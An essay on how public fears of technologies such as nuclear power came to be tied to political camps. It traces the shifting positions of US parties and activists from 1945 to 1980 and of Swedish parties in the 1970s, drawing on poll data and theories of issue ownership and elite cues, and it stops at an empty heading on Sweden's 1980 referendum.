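# How Nuclear Power, GM Crops and Vaccines Acquired Political Sides, and Whether AI Acceleration Will

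## What it means for a party to own the risks of a technology

Public fear of a new technology often becomes tied to one political camp. In the United States, opposition to nuclear power became a cause of the left during the 1970s, and distrust of vaccines moved to the right during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many Europeans worried about genetically modified crops, but that worry never became firmly tied to either American party. Scholars disagree about how these fears acquire political sides. Some think each camp's values or interests fixed the sides from the start. Others think the outcome was close to an accident, in which prominent people happened to take a position first and their followers adopted it. Some researchers and executives now say that AI systems are speeding up AI research, so that each advance helps produce the next. Most people have no settled view of these claims, and it is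 unclear which camp, if any, will come to believe or dismiss them.

In the 1950s both American parties promoted nuclear power, but they disagreed over who should build the reactors and how fast. In 1956 two Democrats, Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee and Representative Chet Holifield of California, introduced a bill directing the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of the technology, to build six large nuclear plants in different regions. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, suspected a scheme for an "atomic TVA", a nuclear version of the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority created under Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The bill passed the Senate easily and failed in the House by twelve votes. According to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), a history written for the Department of Energy, the Democrats attacked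 President Eisenhower's programme that year for being too slow, not for being dangerous.

The Democratic Party promised in its 1956 platform to accelerate civilian atomic power by building a variety of demonstration reactors. It also promised a survey of radiation hazards from bomb tests and reactor operations, but that pledge came fifth in a list of six that began with expansion. By 1980 the party's priorities had changed. A year after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, it declared that no plant could operate unless it met the safety recommendations of the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter had set up to investigate the accident, and that states must be able to reject unsafe sites for nuclear waste. Liberal activists had by then been fighting new reactors for years. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a paper on the cultural sources of opinion about nuclear energy,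 dates the realignment to the 1970s. The basic physics of reactors had not changed since 1956, so physics alone cannot explain the change of sides.

### Association, trust and worry

People who say that a party "owns" an issue may mean that voters trust the party to handle it, that voters think of the party when the issue comes up, or that the party's supporters care about it most. Surveys show that these are not always true of the same party.

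Political scientists usually say a party owns an issue when voters trust it more to handle that issue. Petrocik's *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (1996) argued that candidates stress the problems on which their party has a reputation for competence, and found that pattern in presidential campaigns from 1960 to 1992. Election results also tended to depend on which problems concerned voters. The American parties' reputations are fairly stable. According to Warner's *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions*, voters trust Democrats more on the environment, healthcare, education and the safety net, and Republicans more on immigration, crime, defence and low taxes. Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013) found that the parties neither perform better nor offer more popular policies on the issues they own, but do give those issues priority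 when they legislate and spend.

Voters can associate a party with an issue without thinking it the best party to handle it. In *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012) asked Belgian voters which party spontaneously came to mind for each of several issues, adding that it need not be the party whose position they found most compelling. In a web panel of 6,624 Flemish voters, 95 percent linked the environment to the Greens. When the same voters rated how suitable each party was to deal with the environment, only 59 percent put the Greens at the top, and many gave top marks (ties counted) to the Liberals or the Christian Democrats. Across all the issues and parties, the two measures were almost unrelated. The panel was not a representative sample, but a smaller representative survey produced similar associations, with 87 percent naming the Greens for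 the environment.

The competence ratings were also flawed because they correlated strongly (0.68) with how much respondents liked the party's ideas in general, while association hardly did (0.05). A question about trust therefore partly measures party loyalty, and association is a better guide to which party has attached itself to a danger. Association also had a small effect on voting, but only among voters who thought the issue important, who were more likely to vote for the party they associated with it. A party known for warning about reactors would gain little from that reputation until people began to care about reactors.

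Differences in voters' own worry about an issue are usually measured by the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the supporters of two parties on the same survey question. This gap can be close to zero even when one party owns the issue in the sense that voters trust it more to handle it. Americans consistently name the Republicans as better on crime, yet in 2018 nearly equal shares of Democrats (47 percent) and Republicans (49 percent) called violent crime a very big problem.

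A party or faction owns the risk of a technology, as distinct from owning the issue, when the public knows it for warning about that technology and its supporters are clearly more worried than the other side's. A faction here is an organised group that can change its allies, such as the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s. The definition need not include trust, because a party may earn trust on a technology by promoting it, as the Democrats tried to do in 1956. A weaker condition, political coding, often comes earlier. A claim is politically coded when the public associates it with the left or the right, regardless of its content.

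### How opinions come to follow party

Few people study reactor design or vaccine trials. Most rely on cues, which are signals of where a trusted person or party stands. Political scientists call the people who give these cues elites, a group that includes politicians, commentators, prominent experts, executives, activists and anyone else whose position others can see and follow.

Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) turned this into a model with three steps, Receive, Accept and Sample. People differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics, so a leader's message reaches only some of them. Those who receive it tend to accept it, unless they notice a cue that it comes from the other side. When an interviewer later asks for an opinion, they answer by sampling the considerations at the top of their minds. The model implies that when the leaders of both parties agree,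 attentive people of every leaning move towards the shared position. When the leaders divide, attentive people divide with them, while people who seldom follow the news barely move.

Zaller's best-known illustration is President Nixon's announcement of wage and price controls in the late summer of 1971. Controls were a major departure from his own Republican administration's policy, but commentators across the political spectrum welcomed them as a necessary step against inflation. A Columbia University survey of political activists was under way at the time. In the chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects*, Zaller reports that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37 to 82 percent almost immediately. Support among Democratic activists, who already tended to favour controls, hardly changed.

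Some retellings overstate the shift. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019), for example, describes an about-face among the Republican rank and file, but the 45-point jump was among activists. Gallup's polls of the whole public moved by about 10 points, which could reflect many Republicans changing their minds or a few people of every kind doing so. Nixon was also not a first mover, meaning an elite who takes a visible position before most people have an opinion. He spoke late, and he moved party activists even though most of them had not supported controls. The case is good evidence that cues work on attentive partisans, but it is not evidence that the earliest cue lasts and, if anything, suggests that it doesn't.

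*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller's essay revising his own book, shows the same pull in more recent surveys, from 2007 and 2011, about the federal budget deficit. In both years, supporters of the party out of the White House were more likely to call the deficit an important problem, Democrats under George W. Bush and Republicans under Barack Obama, and the best-informed partisans differed most. The Vietnam War provides a finer test. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more favourable to the war because the loud pro-war message was the one that reached them. Highly informed liberals had also heard the fainter antiwar message, and they turned against the war. If liberals had simply been reasoning from shared values to a conclusion, both groups should have moved in the same direction.

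Opinions line up with party, a process called sorting, when people adopt their party's view or move to a party that shares their own. Both happened with abortion. Among the best-informed respondents in one long-running American survey, the correlation between party and abortion attitudes rose from 0.04 in 1982 to 0.36 in 1997. Zaller cites research finding that informed partisans who cared little about abortion tended to adopt the party's view, while some of those who cared a lot changed parties instead. A widening partisan gap on a technology may therefore mean either that a party has persuaded its voters or that worried people have moved to the party that shares their worry.

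### Four explanations, and what each predicts

On the path-dependence view, which side a party takes depends on early events that could have gone otherwise. In an opinion cascade, someone visible takes a position, followers copy it, later followers copy them, and soon the party has a side. Macy and colleagues, who tested this by asking parallel groups of Americans the same unfamiliar questions, argue that divisions that look deep-rooted may come from a tipping process that could as easily have tipped the other way. If they are right, parties should rarely switch sides once the sides are established, and countries with similar values and industries should sometimes end up with opposite camps worried about the same technology. Sweden, where the farmers' Centre Party led the opposition to reactors, is an obvious place to look for such a difference.

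Others look for intrinsic fit, meaning that an issue appeals to one side because of its existing values, before anyone gives a cue. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic statement of this view in *Risk and Culture* (1982), which asked why alarm about pollution had spread so suddenly through the West, particularly in the United States. They answered that people choose which dangers to fear, and in doing so defend one form of social organisation and attack another. Someone who dislikes hierarchy and concentrated power has reason to fear reactors run by large companies and secretive agencies, and to doubt the experts who call them safe. Later work in this tradition, such as *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, measures people's cultural worldviews and studies the social and psychological mechanisms that connect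 them to beliefs about danger. On this account an early speaker hardly matters, since someone in the egalitarian camp would eventually have taken up the cause.

An analyst can find a fit for almost any outcome after the fact. Distrust of private power companies drew Democrats towards federal reactors in 1956, and the same distrust could turn their successors against commercial reactors twenty years later. The explanation is of little use unless it can predict which camp will worry, or at least identify the same kind of camp across countries. It does allow for reversal when a technology comes to mean something else. *Nuclear Cognition* treats climate change as an opportunity for such a reversal, because it gives egalitarian elites a new way to think about reactors.

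One explanation is that organised groups push parties to take positions that serve their interests. Zaller now thinks his 1992 book greatly overstated the role of scientific experts as the source of new party positions. He instead credits "policy demanders", the interest groups and activists who join a party's nominating coalition to get politicians committed to their cause. Feminists gained this influence among Democrats despite resistance from union leaders, and religious conservatives gained it among Republicans from the 1980s. Voters then followed. For a technology, the relevant groups would be donors, unions, farmers and the firms that sell it or compete with it. The 1956 fight between advocates of public power and private utilities fits this explanation well. If the explanation is right, which party worries about a technology should vary between countries depending on who stands to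 gain, and a party should change its position when its coalition changes, with its voters following some time later.

Finally, accidents and evidence may shape how people see a technology's risks, but they can't explain a partisan gap on their own. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of the field, describes a technical approach that defines a risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by the probability of exposure to it. If people judge roughly in that way, they should become more worried after a meltdown and less worried after decades of safe operation, whatever their party. A partisan gap needs a further cause, such as one party's voters living nearer the plants or hearing different news. Research on war supports a similar conclusion. Zaller reports that Adam Berinsky, a political scientist, compared casualties and partisan cues as influences on American support for wars from the Second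 World War to Iraq, and largely found that the cues mattered more.

Comparisons between countries also complicate this explanation. For *Nuclear Politics*, Jasper (1990) interviewed a hundred managers, policymakers and activists in France, Sweden and the United States. The three countries had very similar nuclear policies at the time of the 1973–74 oil crisis. Afterwards, France built more reactors than it needed, the United States cancelled most of its orders, and Sweden finished its planned plants but decided to phase out nuclear energy by 2010. Jasper's account gives weight to cultural meanings, individual biographies and the discretion of elites, which lends some support to both fit and path dependence. However, he studied government policy, and a country can change its policy without its parties switching sides.

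| Explanation | Differences between similar countries | Reversals over time | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependence | Opposite camps may own the same risk, depending on who spoke first | Uncommon once the sides have set | The side changes from group to group with the first answers |
| Intrinsic fit | The same kind of camp worries everywhere | Slow, after the technology's meaning or the camp's values change | The same party takes the same side each time, give or take chance |
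| Interests | The side varies with who gains and who loses | Follow a change in a party's coalition or in who profits | Strangers' answers matter little; cues from one's own group and real stakes matter more |
| Events | Worry rises where accidents happen or evidence is worst | Both parties move in the same direction after the news | Facts move both parties alike, whoever supplies them |

Timing will often be the hardest thing to judge. Zaller warns that cues are partly a response to opinion, because politicians take the positions they guess voters will want by the next election. President Kennedy privately thought the United States had no prospect of staying in Vietnam, but believed he could not give it up to the Communists and be re-elected. A politician who speaks first about a technology may also be voicing what the party's supporters were about to think. Crediting that politician with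 shaping their opinion requires some evidence that the party could have gone the other way, such as a divided leadership, a narrow internal vote, or a sister party abroad that took the opposite side.

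## Nuclear power in the United States, 1945 to 1980

In 1956, Democrats attacked Eisenhower for building reactors too slowly, continuing an argument that had begun just after Hiroshima over whether the government or private companies should control atomic energy. Most Democrats wanted a federal monopoly under a civilian commission, which Republicans called socialism. According to Lanouette (1985), a journalist who covered the industry, the Republican representative Clare Boothe Luce said a Soviet commissar could have written the Democrats' bill. President Truman signed the bill in August 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, had helped to run the Tennessee Valley Authority.

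Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 1954 and changed the law so that utilities could finance, build and own reactors. Gore and Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, both Democrats, sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the commission for Congress. They had wanted the government to build and run the plants, but coal companies saw federal reactors as rivals and lobbied against the idea. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, also a Democrat, continued to push for federal nuclear power at Hanford, the federal site in his state that made plutonium for bombs. In 1958 he helped persuade Congress to pay for a plutonium reactor that could later generate electricity as well. Private utilities opposed adding the generators, and Congress approved them only in 1962, with a group of public utilities paying.

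In their 1960 platform, the Democrats accused the Republicans of letting American leadership in atomic development slip and promised to keep developing experimental and prototype power plants. Democratic leaders had therefore publicly supported nuclear power before most voters had an opinion on it. If the earliest cue from party leaders determined voters' views, Democratic voters should have continued to support it.

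### Early warnings

The first warnings about reactors came from people inside the nuclear programme. In 1954 the physicist George Weil told a meeting of the industry's promotional group that the core of a water-cooled reactor could overheat if a pump or valve failed. He also repeated a concern of Edward Teller, the first head of the commission's committee on reactor safety, that a great enough fool could make any safety system fail. A study ordered by the Joint Committee and published in 1957 described a serious accident as a remote possibility but estimated that the worst case might kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. Teller was a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb and of nuclear power, so his concern would not have marked reactor safety as a left-wing cause.

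Labour unions brought the first big legal challenge. In 1956 Strauss's commission allowed a group of companies led by Detroit Edison to start building a breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it burns, 29 miles from Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers had doubted that anyone knew enough to guarantee its safe operation. Senator Anderson protested, and the United Auto Workers and other unions sued, winning on appeal in 1960 but losing in the Supreme Court in 1961. The unions and their Democratic allies still wanted nuclear power, but they objected to a private company building an untried reactor near a big city with the approval of a Republican appointee they distrusted. This is good early evidence for intrinsic fit, since distrust of business and of secretive officials produced a complaint about safety well before the environmental movement of the 1970s.

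Other early opponents lived near the proposed sites. In 1962 the utility Consolidated Edison applied to build a large reactor at Ravenswood, in Queens, New York. According to Pope's *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, politicians and residents organised against it, Lilienthal testified that he would not dream of living in Queens if the company built it, and the company withdrew within a year. In northern California, Pacific Gas and Electric gave up a site at Bodega Bay in 1964 after a dispute about an earthquake fault. These campaigns were local and not clearly aligned with either party. In a national poll that year, 45 percent of Americans expected nuclear power to be a benefit to mankind and 28 percent a curse, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*.

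Scientists gave the critics national standing around 1970. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the commission's laboratory in Livermore, California, argued that its radiation limits were far too loose. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded by academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work, and the commission held long hearings on the systems in 1972 and 1973. Opponents also went to court. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the commission to consider environmental effects when it licensed plants, but another ruled that Minnesota could not set stricter limits on radioactive discharges than the commission's. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976) noted that none of these cases had addressed whether the country should use nuclear power at all. Opponents who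 wanted to raise that question had good reason to turn to legislatures and voters.

Many of the new activists came from campaigns against war and nuclear weapons. The commission both made bombs and promoted reactors, and the biologist Barry Commoner, a leading environmentalist, wrote that he had learned about the environment from the fallout of its weapons tests. Of the people who demonstrated against nuclear power in Washington in May 1979, 67 percent had been at least somewhat active against the Vietnam War, according to Firebaugh's *Public Attitudes and Information on the Nuclear Option* (1980). But fear of the bomb had not always led the left to reject reactors. In 1962, when that fear was at its height, the radical Students for a Democratic Society called for more atomic power plants in its founding manifesto, the Port Huron Statement. The distrust of government and large companies that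 grew during the Vietnam years probably mattered more than fear of the bomb.

### The Sierra Club changes its mind

The Sierra Club, one of the country's oldest conservation groups, at first saw reactors as a way to save rivers and landscapes. Lorenzini (2016), in *Nuclear power*, writes that it supported them in the 1950s under the slogan "Atoms, not dams". He says pressure from other environmentalists and years of internal debate led its board to adopt an antinuclear policy in 1974, by nine votes to four. The two scientists on the board voted against it because they expected it to mean more coal. Lorenzini co-founded the reactor company NuScale Power and thinks ideology led environmentalists astray, so his account needs checking.

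In 1966 the Sierra Club's board accepted Diablo Canyon, on the California coast, as a site for Pacific Gas and Electric's reactors so that the company would leave the nearby Nipomo Dunes alone. Some members forced a vote the next year, and the membership upheld the decision by about two to one. David Brower, the club's executive director and an opponent of the deal, lost his post in 1969 after wider quarrels with the board. He then founded Friends of the Earth, which soon campaigned against nuclear power.

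The 1974 policy was milder than "antinuclear" suggests. The club opposed new reactors until the country had adopted policies to curb energy overuse and unnecessary economic growth, solved the problems of safety, waste and theft of bomb material, and set up regulators able to enforce the conditions. Lorenzini is right that the dispute was partly over what kind of society environmentalists wanted, as the condition on growth shows. The other conditions concerned problems that the government's own scientists were still debating. The club's reversal is hard to explain by path dependence, because its leaders had publicly endorsed a specific nuclear site and its members had backed them in a vote, yet the endorsement lasted only eight years.

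### The 1976 ballot measures

By 1974 the local campaigns had become a national movement. Ralph Nader, a consumer advocate known for attacking car manufacturers, held a national conference of opponents of nuclear power that November. In 1976 activists put measures on the ballot in seven states. California voted first, in June, on Proposition 15, which its supporters presented as a safety law and its opponents as a disguised ban.

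The proposition set two conditions for nuclear power. The federal Price-Anderson Act limited the industry's liability for any one accident to $560 million. If that limit remained in place a year after the vote, existing plants would have to run at 60 percent of capacity. The state legislature also had to find, by a two-thirds majority, that reactors' safety systems worked and that their waste could be stored safely. Otherwise, companies could build no new plants, and the existing ones would gradually close, the last by 1987.

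According to Environmental Law Reporter, the proposition's opponents had $7 million, mainly from utilities and reactor manufacturers, and its supporters had $1 million. The federal Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the commission's promotional work, shipped nearly 80,000 pronuclear pamphlets to the state in April. GAO's *Federal Attempts to Influence the Outcome* (1978), a review by Congress's audit office, confirmed that the agency had significantly increased its publicity before the vote. Three General Electric engineers resigned that February and campaigned for the proposition. On the left, the scientists' group Science for the People distributed *Nuclear Power*, a pamphlet by Brown, FitzGerald and colleagues (1976) that disputed the official forecasts of the state's electricity needs.

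Less than a week before the vote, the legislature passed three bills that barred new plants unless it was satisfied with federal progress on fuel reprocessing and waste disposal. The bills may have persuaded undecided voters that they could safely reject the harsher measure. Voters rejected it two to one, and voters in the other six states rejected their own measures in November.

Governor Jerry Brown of California, a Democrat, became one of the most prominent politicians to oppose nuclear power, but activists had been at work for a decade before he gave Democratic voters a clear cue. He stayed neutral on Proposition 15 and signed the milder bills. In 1978 his administration opposed Sundesert, a nuclear plant planned for the California desert. After Three Mile Island he asked federal regulators to close a reactor near Sacramento, spoke at the Washington demonstration, and made opposition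 to nuclear power part of his campaign against President Carter for the 1980 Democratic nomination.

### Did voters divide before their leaders?

National polls from the 1970s do not clearly show whether Democrats and Republicans differed over nuclear power, because the main published summaries do not divide respondents by party. *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981) screened about 230 surveys conducted up to June 1981 and compared people by sex, education, income, occupation, age and region, but had no section on party. The omission suggests that researchers didn't yet think of the issue in party terms, although it does not prove that there was no partisan gap. The review *Nuclear reactions* found that most demographic factors other than gender had only a modest influence on attitudes. The best substitute for party data is evidence from California about ideology.

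For *Evaluating nuclear power*, Hensler and Hensler (1979) interviewed a probability sample of Californians twice around the vote. Most knew very little about nuclear plants, and what they knew had almost nothing to do with whether they approved of them. People opposed nuclear power mainly because they thought it risky, and the belief most closely tied to opposition was that radioactive waste would harm future generations. The researchers found no sign that ordinary people's opposition was part of a wider ideology or strongly linked to social background. They did not study activists, who may have been quite different.

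A post-election survey in Sacramento County, which voted 60 to 40 against Proposition 15, produced a different result. *Voter attitudes on the 1976 California nuclear initiative* reports a broad link between conservative identification and voting no. The two findings are compatible, because voters could judge the safety of reactors without regard to ideology and still rely on their general view of regulation when voting on a complicated law that business was spending millions to defeat. Views on nuclear power were also only loosely connected to views on the environment. Webber's *Is Nuclear Power Just Another Environmental Issue?* (1982) classed 35 percent of its California respondents as holding "inconsistent" views on the two.

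Voters may also have been slow to divide because they did not want politicians' advice. In a Harris poll that Firebaugh cites, 58 percent of the public had a great deal of confidence in what scientists said about nuclear energy, and 34 percent in what leading environmentalists said. Presidential candidates tied for last at 5 percent. People often follow their party's cues without admitting it, so the poll understates how much a candidate could sway them. Still, it suggests that scientists and environmentalists had more influence on this issue than politicians did.

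### From the 1972 platform to 1980

The parties' official positions on nuclear power moved apart during the 1970s. In 1972 the Democratic Party still listed nuclear power among the energy sources that deserved more research, including research on a cleaner breeder reactor. In 1976 the party wrote that the country should depend on nuclear power no more than necessary, under stronger safety standards, and that the government should be honest about its dangers. The Republican Party (1976) called uranium the best intermediate solution to the energy crisis and wanted to speed up its use.

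The presidential candidates in 1976 were closer on nuclear power than their parties' platforms were. Carter, who had worked on the navy's reactor programme, said in a debate that he would not cut out atomic power altogether, as transcribed in Atomic Insights' *Quotes from 1976 presidential debates*. President Ford, in his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976), called nuclear energy one of the best hopes for meeting world demand, but warned about the plutonium that reactors produce. Voters who took their cues from the candidates would have heard only a difference of emphasis.

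Some Democrats had gone further before the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1978 the state party in Maine, which had one nuclear plant, declared that it wanted no more until someone had shown how to manage the waste, according to Maine: An Encyclopedia. *The 1980 Democratic National Platform* (Democratic National Committee, 1980) promised to retire nuclear plants in an orderly way as alternative fuels became available, which went beyond the position that Carter, who was still president, had run on in 1976. The Republicans again called for faster use of nuclear power. The Democrats' shift roughly followed the order that Zaller's later account of parties would predict, in which activists move first and pull a cautious presidential candidate along.

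### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a pump failure at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown after operators misread their instruments and shut down emergency cooling. Little radiation escaped. Millions of Americans had recently seen *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown, and the accident dominated television news for a week.

Support for nuclear power fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident and then partly recovered. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, tracks responses to a question from Louis Harris's firm about building more plants. Supporters led by 26 points before the accident and by one point just after it. Their lead was back to 19 points by August 1979, disappeared in the autumn when the Kemeny Commission reported, and stood at 12 points in January 1980.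 Lanouette writes that another firm, Cambridge, found a majority opposed for the first time after the accident. That majority must have come later, because Cambridge's figures still showed more support than opposition at the start of 1980.

Some of the decline often blamed on the accident also came before it. In October 1978 a Harris poll found people opposed to a plant in their own community by 56 percent to 35. Rankin and colleagues trace a steady fall in acceptance of local plants back to the early 1970s, while support for building plants somewhere in the country held up until the accident. Lorenzini's statement that public attitudes did not begin to turn until 1980 is therefore wrong about local plants. Utilities had also cancelled forty reactor orders in the four years before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

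Opinion on nuclear safety barely changed after the Three Mile Island accident. Between October 1978 and April 1979, the share of people calling reactors "very safe" fell from 26 to 21 percent, but the share calling them "somewhat safe" rose from 38 to 46 percent. Men's support for nuclear power returned almost to its earlier level, while women's did not recover in the following two years. The accident did harden opinion somewhat, since fewer people were neutral about the antinuclear movement three months afterward than a year before. These polls do not show that Democrats reacted more strongly than Republicans, and the accident could hardly have caused a party division that was already visible in the 1976 platforms. Voters did not adopt the activists' demands either. Only 15 to 20 percent of the public wanted to close all plants permanently, and in 1980 voters in Maine, Missouri and South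 Dakota rejected strict measures against nuclear power. Oregon voters did pass a measure that required voter approval for any new plant and blocked construction until a federal waste site was available.

### The press and the experts

Journalists presented nuclear power as progress for most of the postwar period. *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, 1989) traces how this changed between 1945 and the 1980s in television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns. It sorts the coverage into interpretive "packages", each built around a central idea. The idea behind the progress package was that society should commit itself to technological development and growth. Competing packages were built around ideas that included companies and officials escaping public accountability, the technology being out of control,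 and nuclear power being a devil's bargain with large benefits and terrible consequences. Another package, "soft paths", was built around support for small-scale renewable energy and a less wasteful way of life.

The progress frame had little competition in the early years, but critical frames gained ground in the 1970s. After Three Mile Island, accountability and runaway technology became the main ways of interpreting the news, according to research summarised in Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, and *Time* put the damaged plant on its cover under the words "Nuclear Nightmare". Gamson and Modigliani argued that this history helps explain puzzling poll results, including the decline in support before the accident, its recovery once the publicity faded, and people's greater willingness to accept reactors in general than one near home. They treated news coverage and public opinion as parallel systems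 for making sense of an issue, each affecting the other. Their evidence supports a connection between the two, but cannot show how many people a particular frame persuaded. It does show that a technology's dominant meaning can change after twenty years without much dispute.

Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that certain elites' worries about new technologies partly expressed deeper ideological objections to American society. To test this, they surveyed leaders of various groups, including scientists and journalists, about nuclear energy and politics, and compared the answers with news coverage and with what the public thought scientists believed. They concluded that judgements of nuclear risk were partly ideological, that journalists' politics influenced their coverage, and that the coverage was partly to blame for the public's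 mistaken idea of scientists' views. The public trusted scientists most on nuclear energy, so a mistake about their views could have mattered a good deal.

Ideology and fear of reactors may go together without one disguising the other. Someone who believed that officials had hidden a reactor's dangers might well become more critical of American institutions, and surveys that measure both attitudes at once cannot establish which came first. Rothman and Lichter also described elites, whereas Hensler and Hensler found no such ideology among ordinary Californians. Together, the studies suggest that nuclear power had acquired a political side among activists and professionals while most of the public still judged it by how dangerous it seemed.

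### Would the left have turned against it anyway?

The case for intrinsic fit rests on what reactors had come to stand for. Firebaugh, who wanted better public information about nuclear energy, wrote that its opponents favoured decentralised technology and participatory democracy, and saw nuclear energy as a symbol of everything wrong with society. In 1973 the economist E. F. Schumacher set out that outlook in a popular book, *Small Is Beautiful*, and in 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins turned it into an energy policy that relied on efficiency and renewable sources instead of reactors. The auto workers' lawsuit shows that some on the left already distrusted the companies and officials behind reactors in the 1950s.

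Not all the fear came from these values. In one study that Firebaugh describes, members of the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while risk experts ranked it twentieth. But league members in a follow-up study estimated that nuclear power would kill about 20 Americans in an average year, against 28,000 for motor vehicles. They seem to have worried less about the expected number of deaths than about the possibility of a catastrophe they could neither see nor control. Conservatives could share that worry, and some at local sites did.

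The Democrats of 1956 showed that distrust of big business could also lead people to want more reactors. That distrust later turned against reactors partly because private utilities owned the plants, while federal officials shielded the owners from liability and state regulation. A Republican Congress passed the 1954 law that allowed private ownership, and the law might have been different under a Democratic one. A political decision therefore helped to create the link between distrust of big business and opposition to nuclear power, which later looked natural. In France, a state-owned utility built the reactors under centralised planning, but an antinuclear movement developed there too.

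Leadership could have affected the timing. Henry Jackson, who still favoured nuclear power, won the Massachusetts and New York primaries in 1976 and was for a time one of Carter's main rivals for the Democratic nomination. If Jackson had been the nominee, the party would probably have been friendlier to reactors that year. It would still have had to deal with the activists in California and New England, who had built their movement without a presidential candidate leading it.

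## Nuclear power in Sweden and Austria, 1970 to 2026

While left-wing activists were turning the Democrats against reactors in the United States, nuclear power met different opponents in Sweden and Austria. The non-socialist Centre Party was the first large Swedish party to reject it. In Austria, a Socialist government wanted to open the country's first nuclear plant, and the conservative opposition withdrew its support. These divisions suggest that left and right do not have fixed views on such technologies.

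### The Centre Party breaks away

In 1970 and 1971 every party in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, backed a plan to build eleven reactors. Newspapers paid little attention to the plan, and most people knew nothing about it. In the spring of 1973 the Centre Party, which had been called the Agrarian Party until 1957, came out against the programme. The oil crisis followed half a year later and put energy on the front pages. Holmberg and Hedberg's *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space*, which draws on decades of Swedish election studies, describes the Centre's decision as the most important single event in the conflict and the Centre as the first major party in the world to oppose nuclear power.

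The Centre Party's turn against nuclear power began with a few people. Birgitta Hambraeus, a Centre member of the Riksdag who had been in touch with the Nobel-winning physicist Hannes Alfvén, started to question the nuclear programme in parliament in 1972. Her party wanted to move political power and jobs away from the big cities, which made opposition to huge power stations easy to defend. But it had wanted the same thing when it voted for the reactors two years earlier, so this aim doesn't explain why its position changed.

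The first opinion poll on nuclear power, in December 1973, found that 43 percent of Swedes had no settled view and that 61 percent of the rest wanted more reactors. By January 1975, after a year of campaigning by parties, environmental groups and the power industry, 68 percent of people with a view opposed expansion. The Centre Party had too few supporters to account for so large a swing, so the debate must also have persuaded many people who did not follow its lead.

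### Centre and Social Democratic voters part

In 1974 polls, supporters of the Conservatives (the Moderate Party) were the most favourable to nuclear power, while supporters of the Centre and the governing Social Democrats had very similar views to each other. By spring 1975 all the parties had taken clear positions. The Centre, the Communists and the small Christian Democratic Party opposed expansion, while the Social Democrats, the Conservatives and, less enthusiastically, the Liberals supported it. This split was unusual for Sweden, where the Centre and the Social Democrats were usually next to each other in the middle of the left-right scale. In surveys that year, Centre supporters were the most hostile to nuclear power and Social Democratic supporters the most favourable.

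The table gives the percentage of each party's supporters in favour of nuclear power minus the percentage against, as Holmberg and Hedberg report it.

| Supporters of | 1976 | 1979 | 1980 | 1982 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communists | -30 | -60 | -58 | -58 | -23 |
| Social Democrats | +10 | +18 | +28 | +7 | +22 |
| Centre | -70 | -72 | -68 | -65 | -42 |
| Liberals | -9 | -2 | +24 | -12 | +22 |
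| Conservatives | -5 | +30 | +57 | +30 | +64 |
| Christian Democrats | -73 | -50 | -66 | -70 | +9 |
| All voters | -17 | -5 | +9 | -6 | +12 |

By 1976, a gap of 80 points separated Centre and Social Democratic voters, whose views on nuclear power had been similar two years before. This is the best evidence from the nuclear case that party leaders influenced voters. If rural or anti-industrial values had been enough to turn Centre voters against reactors, those voters should have been more hostile than Social Democrats before the parties took sides, and they were not. However, there were few polls in 1974, and so many people had no opinion that a difference in values might not yet have affected the results.

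The Conservative party favoured nuclear power, yet in 1976 slightly more of its voters opposed it than supported it. During that year's election campaign the Conservatives and Liberals said little about reactors, because they wanted the Centre to go on attacking the Social Democrats. After the election, 95 percent of voters could correctly identify the Centre's position on the issue and 92 percent the Social Democrats', but only 70 percent could identify the Conservatives' and 57 percent the Liberals'. The Social Democrats lost office after four decades, and the nuclear issue was one of the main reasons.

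After the election, the Conservatives and Liberals began to speak up for nuclear power. They entered a coalition under the Centre's leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, and pressed him into letting a finished reactor start, which he had promised not to do. Within half a year of the election, according to the polling firm Sifo, opposition to nuclear power had fallen from 58 to 31 percent among Conservative supporters and from 64 to 35 percent among Liberals. The parties' new message cannot explain the whole drop, because the broken promise had damaged the anti-nuclear cause and opposition fell in every group. But it fell most among supporters of the two parties whose leaders had just changed their message.

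That drop counts against the idea that the first cue settles voters' opinions. Many Conservative and Liberal voters had turned against reactors during two years of intense argument, while their own leaders kept quiet, but they changed their minds when the leaders spoke. They resemble the Republican activists who came to support Nixon's price controls, which were also announced late.

### The 1980 referendum

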